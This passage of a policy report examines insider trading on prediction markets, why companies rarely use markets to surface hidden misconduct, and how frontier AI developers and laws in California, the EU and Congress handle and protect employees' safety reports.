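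Bets on earnings could reward an insider for keeping a fraud quiet. If an auditor discovers that a company has inflated its sales, he could profit by betting that its published figures will beat expectations, but he may lose that bet if he reports the fraud.

### Catching the traders

Polymarket records its trades on a public ledger that shows account addresses rather than names. Anyone can follow money between accounts, and investigators may identify an owner when the money reaches a service that verifies its customers' identities. Prosecutors allege that Michele Spagnuolo, the Google engineer, made more than $1.2 million under the username "AlphaRaccoon". He allegedly looked up the search data with an internal tool open to all Google employees. According to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*, Polymarket said it had flagged the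 trader itself. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) advises companies to keep access logs, which can show who viewed a secret before it affected a price.

An engineer who traded on a faulty pump test would face the same risk. If the company's logs showed that 12 people had opened the test results, its investigators would need to check only those 12 for links to the trading account. An unsigned hotline report could also expose her, but it would leave no payment to trace.

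The exchanges also try to catch insiders. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). Kalshi's staff search social media and employment records for links between traders and events, and check customers' names against lists of paid campaign workers. Kalshi also plans to make some users disclose their employer, PYMNTS reports. Polymarket has referred dozens of its traders to the Justice Department, according to *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026).

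These checks have gaps. Many traders use a broker, which handles the identity check, so the exchange may not recognise insiders before they bet. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of these markets, was considering rules to close that gap, according to its chair, Michael Selig (Asianet Newsable's *CFTC Chairman Michael Selig Talks About Catching Political Figures*).

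### The law on trading with secrets

American courts recognise two kinds of insider trading in shares. In the classical kind, someone who works for a company trades its shares using important secret information, breaching a duty to its shareholders. In misappropriation, someone trades on secret information in breach of a duty to whoever entrusted them with it, such as an employer or client.

National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* explains that only the misappropriation theory of insider trading applies to these markets, because their contracts have no shareholders. The CFTC relies on Rule 180.1, which copies the language of the main securities fraud rule. A separate provision bars people from trading on secrets taken from the federal government. Trading on one's own secret is different. When former congressman George Santos bet on whether he would attend the State of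 the Union address, the CFTC accused him of manipulating the market with misleading statements, not of insider trading.

The CFTC's authority depends on whether these contracts are "swaps", a type of financial derivative. To qualify, a contract must generally depend on an event with a possible financial, economic or commercial consequence, which is easier to show for an invasion than for a list of celebrities. On 26 October 2026 a federal judge in New York allowed the soldier's prosecution to continue. She ruled that the ban on misappropriation covers trading under the commodities law, but left for trial whether the contracts are swaps, according to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026).

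Prosecutors can also charge wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for the soldier's trading charges. A company's secret can support a wire fraud charge only if it has commercial value to the company. The complaint against Spagnuolo therefore alleges that Google's list attracted users, press coverage and advertising.

It is less clear whether evidence of a company's own wrongdoing has commercial value in this sense. But an employee who bet on it could still face a misappropriation charge, and her employer could dismiss her, as OpenAI dismissed its trader. Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026) notes that some exchanges also ban more kinds of insider trading than the law does. The employee could be prosecuted for betting on evidence of securities fraud, even though the SEC might reward her for reporting it.

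New rules are likely to make monitoring easier. In October 2026 the CFTC proposed to write its authority over sports, politics and culture contracts into its regulations (Law360, *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*). On 23 November it adopted permanent rules requiring exchanges and brokers to report data on certain event contracts (CNA, *CFTC finalises permanent data-reporting rules for event contracts*). Neither measure, as reported, creates an exception for people who trade on evidence of wrongdoing.

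### Should insiders be allowed to trade?

Some economists have defended insider trading since Henry Manne's *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966), arguing that it makes prices more accurate. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, made a similar case in 2025, when he praised his exchange for creating a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Polymarket now says it prohibits insider trading.

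David Miller, the CFTC's head of enforcement, says insider trading harms the people whose information the trader takes. An employer may become less willing to share test results with engineers if any of them could sell what they learn.

Other traders lose too. Consider a contract that is equally likely to pay $1 or nothing. If 10% of traders know the outcome and the rest buy or sell at random, a dealer must sell the contract at 55 cents and buy it at 45 to break even. If those prices drive away enough ordinary traders that half of those remaining are insiders, the dealer must sell at 75 cents and buy at 25. Eventually few people without inside information will trade, and insiders will have almost nobody to profit from unless somebody subsidises the market.

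The longer a secret would otherwise have lasted, the more the public gains from a more accurate price. The suspicious bets on OpenAI's browser came at most 40 hours before the launch, so at best they revealed something the public would soon have learned anyway. A falsified pump test might stay hidden for years, so revealing it would help the public far more. But an engineer can't bet on it unless an exchange lists a suitable contract, and she can't collect until somebody else proves her right.

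## Why have market-based reporting schemes rarely been tried?

Private citizens have long been able to start qui tam suits, and short sellers to publish their research, without an official's permission. Many employers have also run forecasting markets. Yagudin and colleagues name 27 organisations that have used them, including Boeing, Chevron and Johnson & Johnson. But no one seems to have set up a market to find misconduct or danger.

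Some markets have come close. Traders have bet on when a private company's chief executive will resign, according to the employment law firm Littler, but they don't have to reveal the reason for the resignation. The closest to a market on danger was a prototype at Waymo, a self-driving car company that grew out of Google. *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes how Schwarz built it after hearing his fellow engineers disagree about which projects would make collisions less likely. The engineers forecast the company's own safety metrics, so they were betting on risks that Waymo already tracked rather than hidden ones. Even so, Schwarz found no manager willing to support it.

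There are eight plausible explanations for why market-based reporting schemes have rarely been tried. Some rest on documents or testimony, and others mostly on reasoning about what traders and managers would do.

### Gambling, derivatives and employment law

Google's first internal prediction market, Prophit, was meant to become a public product, but online gambling was mostly illegal, and Google might have had to follow the policies of 50 states. According to Schwarz, Google hired a lobbying firm and joined Yahoo and Microsoft in asking the Commodity Futures Trading Commission to legalise prediction markets. Two of Prophit's creators went to Washington in March 2010, but by then many people blamed the financial crisis on poorly supervised financial products. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act that July, and the campaign stalled.

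A market open only to staff is legally much safer. Bell (2009) argued in *Private Prediction Markets and the Law* that such markets had a good claim to fall outside the CFTC's authority, and that play-money versions faced no serious legal threat apart from insider trading law. Insider trading law matters for listed companies because an internal price can give employees information that shareholders don't have, such as a 30% chance that the company will have to correct its accounts. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, Bo Cowgill, one of Prophit's founders, told a conference that Google's markets might sometimes spread information in a way that caused legal problems.

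The law can't fully explain why market-based reporting is rare, because companies ran markets on sales and deadlines despite it. They could have run small markets on audit findings under much the same rules. Public exchanges have also become much freer to list event contracts. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) cites CFTC figures showing that exchanges listed about 220 event contracts in 2021 and more than 8,000 in May 2026 alone.

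Play money can't compensate employees for retaliation, and legal risk matters more when the stakes are large enough to do so. Employees also take a risk, because retaliation laws generally protect people who report a suspected violation, and a court might well decide that buying a contract isn't a report.

### Misconduct that nobody can prove

A prediction market pays out only if someone can establish what happened. Suppose an engineer knows that a colleague altered a test record, and a contract pays $1 if an auditor proves it before the contract expires. If she thinks the chance of that is only 10%, the contract is worth about 10 cents to her. If it trades at 15 cents, she can expect to profit by betting that the auditor won't prove it. Her trade would make the record look more trustworthy, even though she knows it is false.

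Reward programmes have a similar weakness, since the SEC pays nothing unless it wins a case. But a whistleblower's documents make a win more likely, whereas a trade gives an auditor no evidence. The engineer could buy contracts and then send the auditor what she knows, much as short sellers publish their research. She would then take all the risks of reporting and could also lose her bet.

Interested groups could also bribe or coerce the person who settles the contract, as the Tony Blair Institute warns. An outside auditor would reduce this risk, but can't rule on evidence that no longer exists.

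A prediction market also depends on somebody thinking of the right question. In 2022 Google ran a forecasting contest about large language models on Gleangen, its second internal market, which Schwarz had launched two years earlier. Six months into the contest, OpenAI released ChatGPT and surprised Google's top executives. Employees who worked closely with Google's own models were much less surprised, but the contest's questions were about Google's progress rather than its competitors'.

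When misconduct is hidden, only people who already know about it would think to propose a market on it. An engineer who proposes a market on whether anyone altered a pump's pressure test has more or less reported the tampering. A company could avoid this problem by asking the same questions about every product, but it would have to guess in advance what sort of misconduct to ask about.

### Warnings that cancel themselves

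In the earlier pump example, the engineer paid $305 for shares that would pay $2,097 if the pump caused a serious incident. She thought there was a 30% chance of that, so her expected profit was $324. If managers notice the higher price and repair the pump, the risk falls to 2%. Her shares are then worth about $42 on average, so she has an expected loss of $263 because managers acted on her warning.

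If she thinks managers are more than about 55% likely to act, she should expect to lose money on that purchase. She could buy fewer shares, but then the price would rise less and managers would get a weaker warning. A fixed rule for acting on the price could make matters worse. If managers promise to repair the pump once the price passes 20 cents, nobody will want to pay 21 cents for a share that will be worth 2 cents after the repair. The price may stop at 19 cents, and managers will do nothing.

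Something similar probably happened at Google when managers responded to traders' pessimism by hiring a senior executive. Anyone who had bet against the hire that quarter presumably lost.

The engineer could try to sell before managers respond. If colleagues push the price from 30 to 40 cents, she can sell all her shares for about $432, a profit of $127. But this rewards her for persuading other traders, whether or not anyone repairs the pump.

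A conditional market would protect her from the loss. Trades would count only if the company released the pump unrepaired, so she would get her $305 back if it decided to repair the pump. But she would still earn nothing for a warning that managers heeded, so she could expect to make less if they were more likely to listen. The company could make sure some trades still count by ignoring some warnings at random, but doing that with a product that might injure people would be indefensible.

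A contract would work better if it paid out on something that a warning helps to reveal. If it pays when a repeat of the pressure test finds a fault, managers who respond to the price by repeating the test help the engineer to collect. A contract that pays if an audit finds an already falsified record works in the same way, because no warning can undo the falsification. Self-defeating warnings are therefore mainly a problem for accidents that haven't happened yet, particularly those that no test can reproduce.

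### Profiting from harm

Macey and Enriques use the term "corruption-prone event contracts" for bets whose outcome a trader can materially influence, and compare these bets to life insurance. The law lets people insure someone whose death would cause them a real loss, but it refuses in advance to recognise a policy that amounts to a wager on a stranger's life, rather than relying on prosecution after a murder.

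A safety market can tempt traders on both sides to let a problem continue or to hide it. A technician with 2,000 shares that each pay $1 if a pump fails gains $2,000 by leaving a loose valve alone. A manager who has bet that an auditor will find nothing gains by destroying the test record. There is little evidence that traders have done such things, perhaps because companies have offered only small prizes and asked about sales and deadlines. A market with larger stakes would be harder to defend.

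A company could ban trading by people who can affect the outcome, but they are often the people who know most. If 12 engineers saw the pump's test results, excluding all 12 would remove the temptation but also lose most of the information.

Macey and Enriques want regulators of public exchanges to refuse contracts that traders can influence or that create severe incentives to disclose confidential information. Otherwise, they would let people trade on knowledge obtained and used lawfully. A contract designed to draw out a company's hidden misconduct would probably fail both tests, because disclosure is its purpose.

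### Too few traders to hide among

An engineer who bets in a company market to warn the directors wants nobody to notice her trade, but the directors learn nothing unless the price moves. Sidley, in *Crossed Wires*, a newspaper column in favour of letting insiders bet on prediction markets, accepts that a large bet moves the price sharply when few people are trading and barely at all when many are. In a small company market, a bet large enough to warn the directors could give her away. If she trades so little that her bets look like random noise, the directors will probably miss the warning. Mondaq's *Prediction Markets Permit Employees to Wager on Anything at Any Time* already advises employers to look for such jumps on public exchanges, because large swings may reveal a leak.

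Subsidies solve only part of this problem, because informed traders still need other traders to hide among. Requiring staff to trade, one of Bell's legal precautions, could provide some cover. If all 150 engineers had to trade every week, taking part would no longer look suspicious. But anyone who saw the individual trades could still identify the person who bet heavily on failure.

Prices for rare events are also unreliable. Macey and Enriques cite a study of more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts, which found that low-priced contracts paid out less often than their prices implied. A manager who saw a price implying a 3% chance of disaster could reasonably suspect the true chance was lower.

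Prediction markets at Google, Ford and Koch forecast fairly well despite their small size, but they covered questions that many employees knew a little about. Nobody appears to have tested whether a company market can reveal a secret that only a few people know.

### A price that lawyers can find

A company might prefer never to create a price history that could be used against it in court. In an American lawsuit, each side can usually make the other hand over relevant records, a process called discovery. Suppose the price of the injury contract reaches 30 cents on 3 March, the company releases the pump on 10 March, and the pump injures someone in June. The victim's lawyer could use the price history to argue that managers knew about the danger and released the pump anyway.

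Hotline reports can also be used against a company in court, and a report that names a faulty valve is much stronger evidence than a market price. Companies keep hotlines anyway, partly because the law requires them and prosecutors give credit for them. A low price might help a company defend itself. But markets pose a particular danger because a company with contracts on 200 products will see a few prices rise for no good reason, and after an accident a lawyer can point to the rise that seems to have predicted it.

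The idea that companies avoid these markets because they fear legal discovery is mostly conjecture. Schwarz lists managers' "desire for plausible deniability when projects fail" among the known obstacles to company markets, but a manager may want deniability to protect his career rather than because he fears a lawsuit. This report cites no published case of a company closing a market because it feared discovery.

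### Managers who don't want the forecast

The testimony about managers is more direct. One Waymo vice-president told Schwarz that his market would help divisions share safety measures, but that this conflicted with his own division's goal of restricting such information. The vice-president may have had a commercial reason, since Waymo had become more secretive after suing Uber in 2017 over technology it said a former engineer had stolen.

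At Google, Schwarz offered to use a market to improve the forecasts that guided purchases of computers, power and land for data centres. Most of the managers responsible accepted that a market would be more accurate, but they had stronger incentives to make the forecasting process transparent, adjustable and accountable. Hundreds of people relied on that process, which also helped decide which parts of the business got scarce computing resources. A new method might have disrupted all of this, and the managers would have gained little from more accurate forecasts.

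Robin Hanson, quoted by Yagudin and colleagues, offers a less charitable explanation. He thinks people who run a hiring committee often want a candidate who suits their own faction, and that a market on which candidate would be best for the company would make this harder to hide. If he is right, managers would like a market on their own misconduct even less.

Several closures have more ordinary explanations, however. Hewlett-Packard's market seems to have ended when its collaboration with academics at Caltech did. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Prophit wound down because its founders left and nobody really knew what to do with it. Cowgill later regretted treating the internal version as a stepping stone to a public product. Cost may have mattered too. Yagudin and colleagues guess that the time employees spent on Google's markets was worth about $1.5 million in wages, with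 a range of $50,000 to $15 million. They are much more confident that companies abandon these markets than about the reasons.

Managers don't always resist. Google gave Gleangen full-time staff in 2022, after years of volunteer work, and was still running it in August 2024. Schwarz blames his long struggle for support mainly on his own failure to learn what managers needed. The law can also override managers' objections. Congress required listed companies to accept complaints about their accounts, whether or not executives wanted them.

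### The Policy Analysis Market

In 2003 public disgust ended a government prediction market before it opened. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had hired Net Exchange to run the Policy Analysis Market, which was to forecast events in the Middle East. Polk, Hanson and colleagues, who worked on it, had announced that live trading would start in September. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) gives examples of possible contracts, such as how fast Egypt's non-oil economy would grow or whether American forces would leave a particular country within two years.

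The website also invited people to suggest topics, and gave terrorist attacks and political assassinations as possible examples, according to Science News. On 28 July two senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, held a press conference to attack the project. In a press release quoted in Scoop's *DARPA's FutureMAP*, they called it a "terror market" that would let anonymous bidders profit from catastrophes. The next day, newspapers called it "grotesque" and "unbelievably stupid", and the government cancelled it, according to *Learning from Terrorism Markets* (Meirowitz and Tucker, 2004).

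The designers had planned to limit bets to a few tens of dollars, which would hardly have paid for an attack, but outsiders couldn't easily have known that. *Hayekian markets reconsidered* (Daniel, 2003), a sceptical blog post, complained that the website seemed to consist of five static pages and that it was unclear whether the public could trade. The project also already had powerful opponents. Because of privacy fears about a separate surveillance programme, the Senate had voted to stop funding the DARPA office that ran the project.

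The episode shows that disgust can end a market within two days. It is weaker evidence about companies, which can run markets without telling the public or asking a legislature for money. A leaked screenshot of employees betting on whether a pump will injure someone would still be very damaging. People seem to tolerate similar bets in other forms, such as life insurance and short selling, and by 2026 traders were betting on the capture of Venezuela's president. A company could probably avoid much of the disgust by having employees bet on whether an inspection will find a fault instead of whether someone will get hurt.

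### Which obstacles could better design remove?

| Obstacle | Basis | Could better design remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal risk | Documents and testimony | Mostly, if only staff trade and stakes are small |
| Misconduct that nobody can prove | Reasoning | Partly, by betting on planned audits |
| Heeded warnings lose the bet | Arithmetic and one likely case at Google | Yes for past misconduct, but not for many future accidents |
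| Traders who cause or hide harm | Reasoning and an analogy with insurance law | Only by limiting stakes or excluding insiders |
| Too few informed traders | Reasoning and some market data | Not when only a few people know |
| Prices as evidence in court | Mostly conjecture | Unclear |
| Managers' resistance | Testimony, with other explanations for closures | Yes, if directors or the law required a market |
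| Disgust at betting on harm | Documents about one government project | Often, by changing what the contract names |

Some of these remedies conflict. Small stakes reduce the legal risk and the temptation to cause harm, but they can't compensate someone who might lose her career. Concealing individual trades protects the engineer only until the price moves far enough to be useful. These conflicts are unavoidable when only a few people know the secret, and they are good reasons not to expect a market to replace a hotline or a reward programme.

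These reasons don't explain why companies haven't tried markets on common problems, such as the audit forecasts suggested earlier. Many employees could contribute to those forecasts, small prizes would probably be enough, and the auditors would settle every contract. The most likely explanation is that the managers who would have to set up such a market have little to gain from it.

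## How are reports handled and protected at frontier AI developers?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, collect reports much as other large employers do, through managers, compliance teams and anonymous hotlines. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, publish rules for handling reports about the safety of their models. California and the European Union protect some of the people who make such reports, but the United States has no federal law specifically for them. Staff have the least protection when they warn about a danger that breaks no law, or when they warn an outsider who isn't a government official.

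### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign even though he had nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI dropped the requirement after journalists reported on the agreements.

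Kokotajlo put about twenty times as much at risk as the manager in the earlier example, whose expected loss from retaliation was $100,000. The agreement was probably also a more reliable deterrent than retaliation, because someone who wants to retaliate first has to work out who made the report, whereas OpenAI could penalise anyone who declined to sign.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

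- Don't ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that staff have already earned.
- Give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth commitment requires much more of a company than the others, because it lets an employee decide that the other channels have failed. OpenAI still rejects it. OpenAI (2026) says current and former staff may not reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, and cites the importance of its technology to national security.

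### Dangers that break no law

The letter's signatories also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because those laws protect people who report lawbreaking and many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

Suppose a tester finds that an unreleased model gives useful advice on making a dangerous virus. Her company adds a filter she thinks is too weak, then releases the model. If no law requires a stronger filter, she has no violation to report. A law that protects anyone who reasonably believes somebody broke the law won't help her, because she knows nobody did. Her employer could fire her for objecting, and in most American states it wouldn't need to give a reason.

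A nuclear engineer with a similar worry has more protection, because detailed safety rules cover most of what can go wrong at a reactor and the Energy Reorganization Act protects workers who raise nuclear safety concerns. Legislators can help AI staff in a similar way by imposing safety duties on developers, so that staff can report breaches, or by protecting reports of serious danger even when no rule was broken. California has done some of both.

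### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI first published its reporting policy in October 2024 and replaced it in January 2026 with a much longer version, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). In December 2025, Anthropic published a narrower policy that covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for testing and safeguarding more capable models. The details of Anthropic's policy below come from *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises staff at AI companies and campaigns for these policies to be public.

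| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services | Employees and board members; apparently also research partners |
| Which concerns count | Breaches of law or company policy, and any good-faith concern that its AI could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, through NAVEX |
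| Who receives them | Compliance team | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer |

OpenAI's reporting policy covers much more than Anthropic's. It lists inadequate safeguards as an example of a safety concern, so the tester with the weak filter could use OpenAI's channel. At Anthropic, she would need to argue that the filter fell short of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic can also rewrite that policy, and a danger that the new version permits would no longer count as a breach. Anthropic has other policies for other kinds of misconduct, but it hadn't published them when AIWI wrote.

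Reports at Anthropic go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was co-founder Jared Kaplan when AIWI wrote. He could understand a technical report and act on it quickly, but a serious drawback is that he might also have helped make the decision being reported. A report about him would go to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is another co-founder and the chief executive's sister. An employee who thinks the founders are taking too much risk may not find either of them reassuring.

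Most other developers disclose far less. By January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies. They may still have internal channels, and listed companies must have one for complaints about their accounting. But without published policies, job candidates can't compare employers' rules before accepting an offer, and outside experts can't point out weaknesses.

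### Two kinds of report at OpenAI

OpenAI treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently, and the choice between them decides how closely anyone looks into a report.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Question the company asks | Did someone break a law or policy? | Did the right people decide, with enough information? |
| Process | Investigators gather documents and interview people | Compliance team reviews it with experts; not a formal investigation |
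| Stated deadlines | Acknowledgement within 2 business days, update within 30 days | None |
| Where on the board it may go | Audit Committee | Safety and Security Committee |

The same event can count as either misconduct or a safety concern. Suppose a product team releases a model without a test that OpenAI's safety rules require. The policy counts an intentional breach of those rules as misconduct, but it also lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, as a safety concern. An employee who notices the missing test usually can't tell whether the team skipped it on purpose. If the compliance team treats her report as a safety concern, it may never interview the people who could say whether the breach was intentional.

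The separate process for safety concerns makes some sense. When two competent engineers read the same test result differently, neither has done anything wrong, but an investigation would treat one of them as a suspect. Asking whether the right people had enough information also addresses a common way that warnings get lost, since a vice-president may never have seen the result. But it helps little when the vice-president saw the result and released the model anyway, because the compliance team can then conclude that the decision was made properly and close the case.

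Reports reach the board only if the compliance team or others inside the company send them there. Under the policy, the team may escalate a safety concern to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board committee, but employees have no right to take a concern to the directors themselves.

OpenAI's stated protections for anonymity are fairly strong. It has run an anonymous hotline since April 2024, and says it can't see the technical data that would identify someone who uses it. Staff can answer follow-up questions through the same system. But the hotline won't protect someone whose report contains facts that only a few people know, which is likely to be common when a small team evaluates a new model.

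Staff may also report to government agencies and Congress without telling the company first. However, the policy lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties, including the media, as misconduct. Independent safety researchers are also third parties, so an employee who shares a worrying test result with them needs permission and must rely on her managers to agree later that she had it.

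### How good are the policies?

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive published by any frontier developer. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the old policy, and found that the new one at least partly addressed eight. It praised the compliance team's larger role, which reduces the role of lawyers whose main duty is to protect the company. Its reviewers included Wim Vandekerckhove, co-author of the British advice-line study. AIWI also checked OpenAI's claims against data that the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had collected for its AI Safety Index.

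AIWI also counted the new deadlines as an improvement, although the policy states them only for misconduct. OpenAI may contact people 30 to 45 days after a case closes to ask whether anyone has retaliated, but it offers this follow-up for complaints such as harassment and discrimination and doesn't mention it for safety concerns.

The policy still has several gaps. It doesn't mention any way for employees to appeal an outcome, and it doesn't explain how independent the compliance team is from executives or whether anyone measures how well the system works. Outside the EU, the company doesn't promise to get people's consent before sharing information that could identify them. Most importantly, the promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable, because an American employment contract usually lets the company dismiss someone at any time, and a court may give that contract more weight than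 a policy.

Anthropic has committed to monitoring its reporting system and having outsiders review it, a commitment AIWI says no other frontier developer had publicly made. It hasn't promised to publish the results, and the evidence published so far consists almost entirely of promises. Publishing the results could show staff how many reports the company received, how many were anonymous and how many people faced retaliation for making them.

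AIWI advises staff to consult a lawyer before they report anything serious internally. It notes that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who reported internally first. That sounds alarming, but most people report internally first anyway, including about 75% of the successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021. If both figures described the same group, those who started internally would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation:

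(0.95 / 0.75) / (0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 6.3

The figures describe different groups, so the true ratio could be much higher or lower. Some difference is almost inevitable, because a company can't easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. An employee who never tells the company also gives it no chance to fix the problem before it releases a model, and there may be no outside agency that can fix it in time.

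### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Breaking a published safety plan used to be an internal matter for the company, but can now be illegal.

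The law also protects a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a rule. She can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone at the company with the power to deal with it.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. According to AIWI, the company must:

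- update the person who reported every month while it investigates
- tell its officers and directors about reports every quarter
- remind staff of their rights every year
- handle reports about senior leaders separately.

OpenAI's policy mentions the law and links to the attorney general's hotline, but it includes none of these four promises explicitly, though the company may still follow them in practice.

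The main weakness of California's AI law is that its definition of a covered employee includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports criticism that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened other safeguards. The definition would exclude a salesperson who learns that a customer is using a model to plan an attack, and might exclude an engineer who trains models but doesn't test them for danger. California's older whistleblower law would still protect them if they reported a suspected violation, but not if they reported a danger that was legal.

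The narrow definition also weakens anonymity. If only those 150 people can safely use the channel, a manager who hears about a report starts with 150 suspects instead of 3,000. OpenAI avoids this by letting everyone use its hotline. AIWI takes this as a sign that the company may regard its whole staff as covered, though a court wouldn't have to agree.

### The European Union and Congress

Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also covered reports that a company broke the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The directive protects a wide group, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former employees. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so someone who thinks a company failed to do so can often report the danger as a possible breach.

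The Directive can also protect people who go public. OpenAI's appendix for EU staff lists the main circumstances in which it may do so: they reported a concern and nobody acted on it in time, they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or going to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. This is close to the fourth commitment in the Right to Warn letter. But most frontier developers do much of their research in the United States, and an engineer fired in San Francisco may get little help from European law.

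The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover much more of the American industry. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with senators from both parties in May 2025. The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers current and former employees and contractors, whatever their job. It would protect them if they reported:

- a violation of federal law involving AI
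- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security weakness that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system.

The second item would help the tester with the weak filter, because she would have to prove only that her belief was reasonable, not that she was right. The bill would protect her if she told a regulator, a member of Congress, her supervisor or a colleague with the authority to act, but not if she told a journalist or an independent safety organisation.

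Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department hadn't reached a final decision after 180 days, she could ask for a jury trial in federal court. The bill borrows its rules of proof from a law that protects airline workers. She would have to show only that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. If she won, she could get her job back, with double her lost pay and her legal costs. No employment contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first, so an exit agreement couldn't take them away.

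The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to the chair of the committee responsible for it. In late September 2026, Senator Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and no vote appears to have followed by early December.

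A bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 has to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Members of Congress have also proposed three broader bills, each of which would create a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Such a regulator would at least give staff somewhere to send a technical warning. The California attorney general's hotline probably has few people who can judge whether a model's safeguards are adequate.

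### Anthropic becomes a listed company

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026 (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, more than any before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

A listed company must publish regular financial reports and describe the main risks to its business. It must also follow the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rules on accounting complaints. The Act protects employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders or breaches of SEC rules, even if they tell only their manager.

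These laws sometimes cover safety problems. Suppose a publicly traded developer tells investors that it tests every model for help with biological weapons before release, and an engineer discovers that it skipped the test for its latest model. She could report this to her manager as possible securities fraud, and Sarbanes-Oxley would protect her if she reasonably believed it was fraud. If she also reported it to the SEC, she might qualify for an award. But if the company had told investors that it sometimes skips the test, it wouldn't have deceived them, and these laws probably wouldn't protect or reward her.

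The listing mainly helps Anthropic staff who report internally. The SEC could already investigate private companies for deceiving investors and reward the people who exposed them. Employees of Google and Meta, which were listed long ago, already had Sarbanes-Oxley protections.

A stock market listing can also give employees more reason to stay silent. Employees with shares in a private company often have to wait years to sell them, whereas those at a listed company can see how much money they would lose that day if a scandal broke.

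### Warnings about security at OpenAI

A reporting channel can fail because nobody acts on the reports it receives, or because the company punishes the people who send them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that he had written a memo the year before calling the company's security far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most valuable secrets. He said he shared the memo with some board members after a serious security incident, and that the human resources department then gave him a formal warning for doing so.

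OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He says the company's stated reason was that he had leaked information by sending a safety document to three outside researchers for comment. He says he had checked it for anything sensitive before sending it. OpenAI said his security concerns hadn't led to his dismissal and disputed his description of its security.

The company has probably changed its defences since then, but outsiders can't tell whether his memo influenced any of the changes. If his account is right, the memo reached the directors because he bypassed his managers, and many hotline reports don't get that far. OpenAI's current policy forbids retaliation for raising a concern in good faith, but it still doesn't give employees a direct route to the board.

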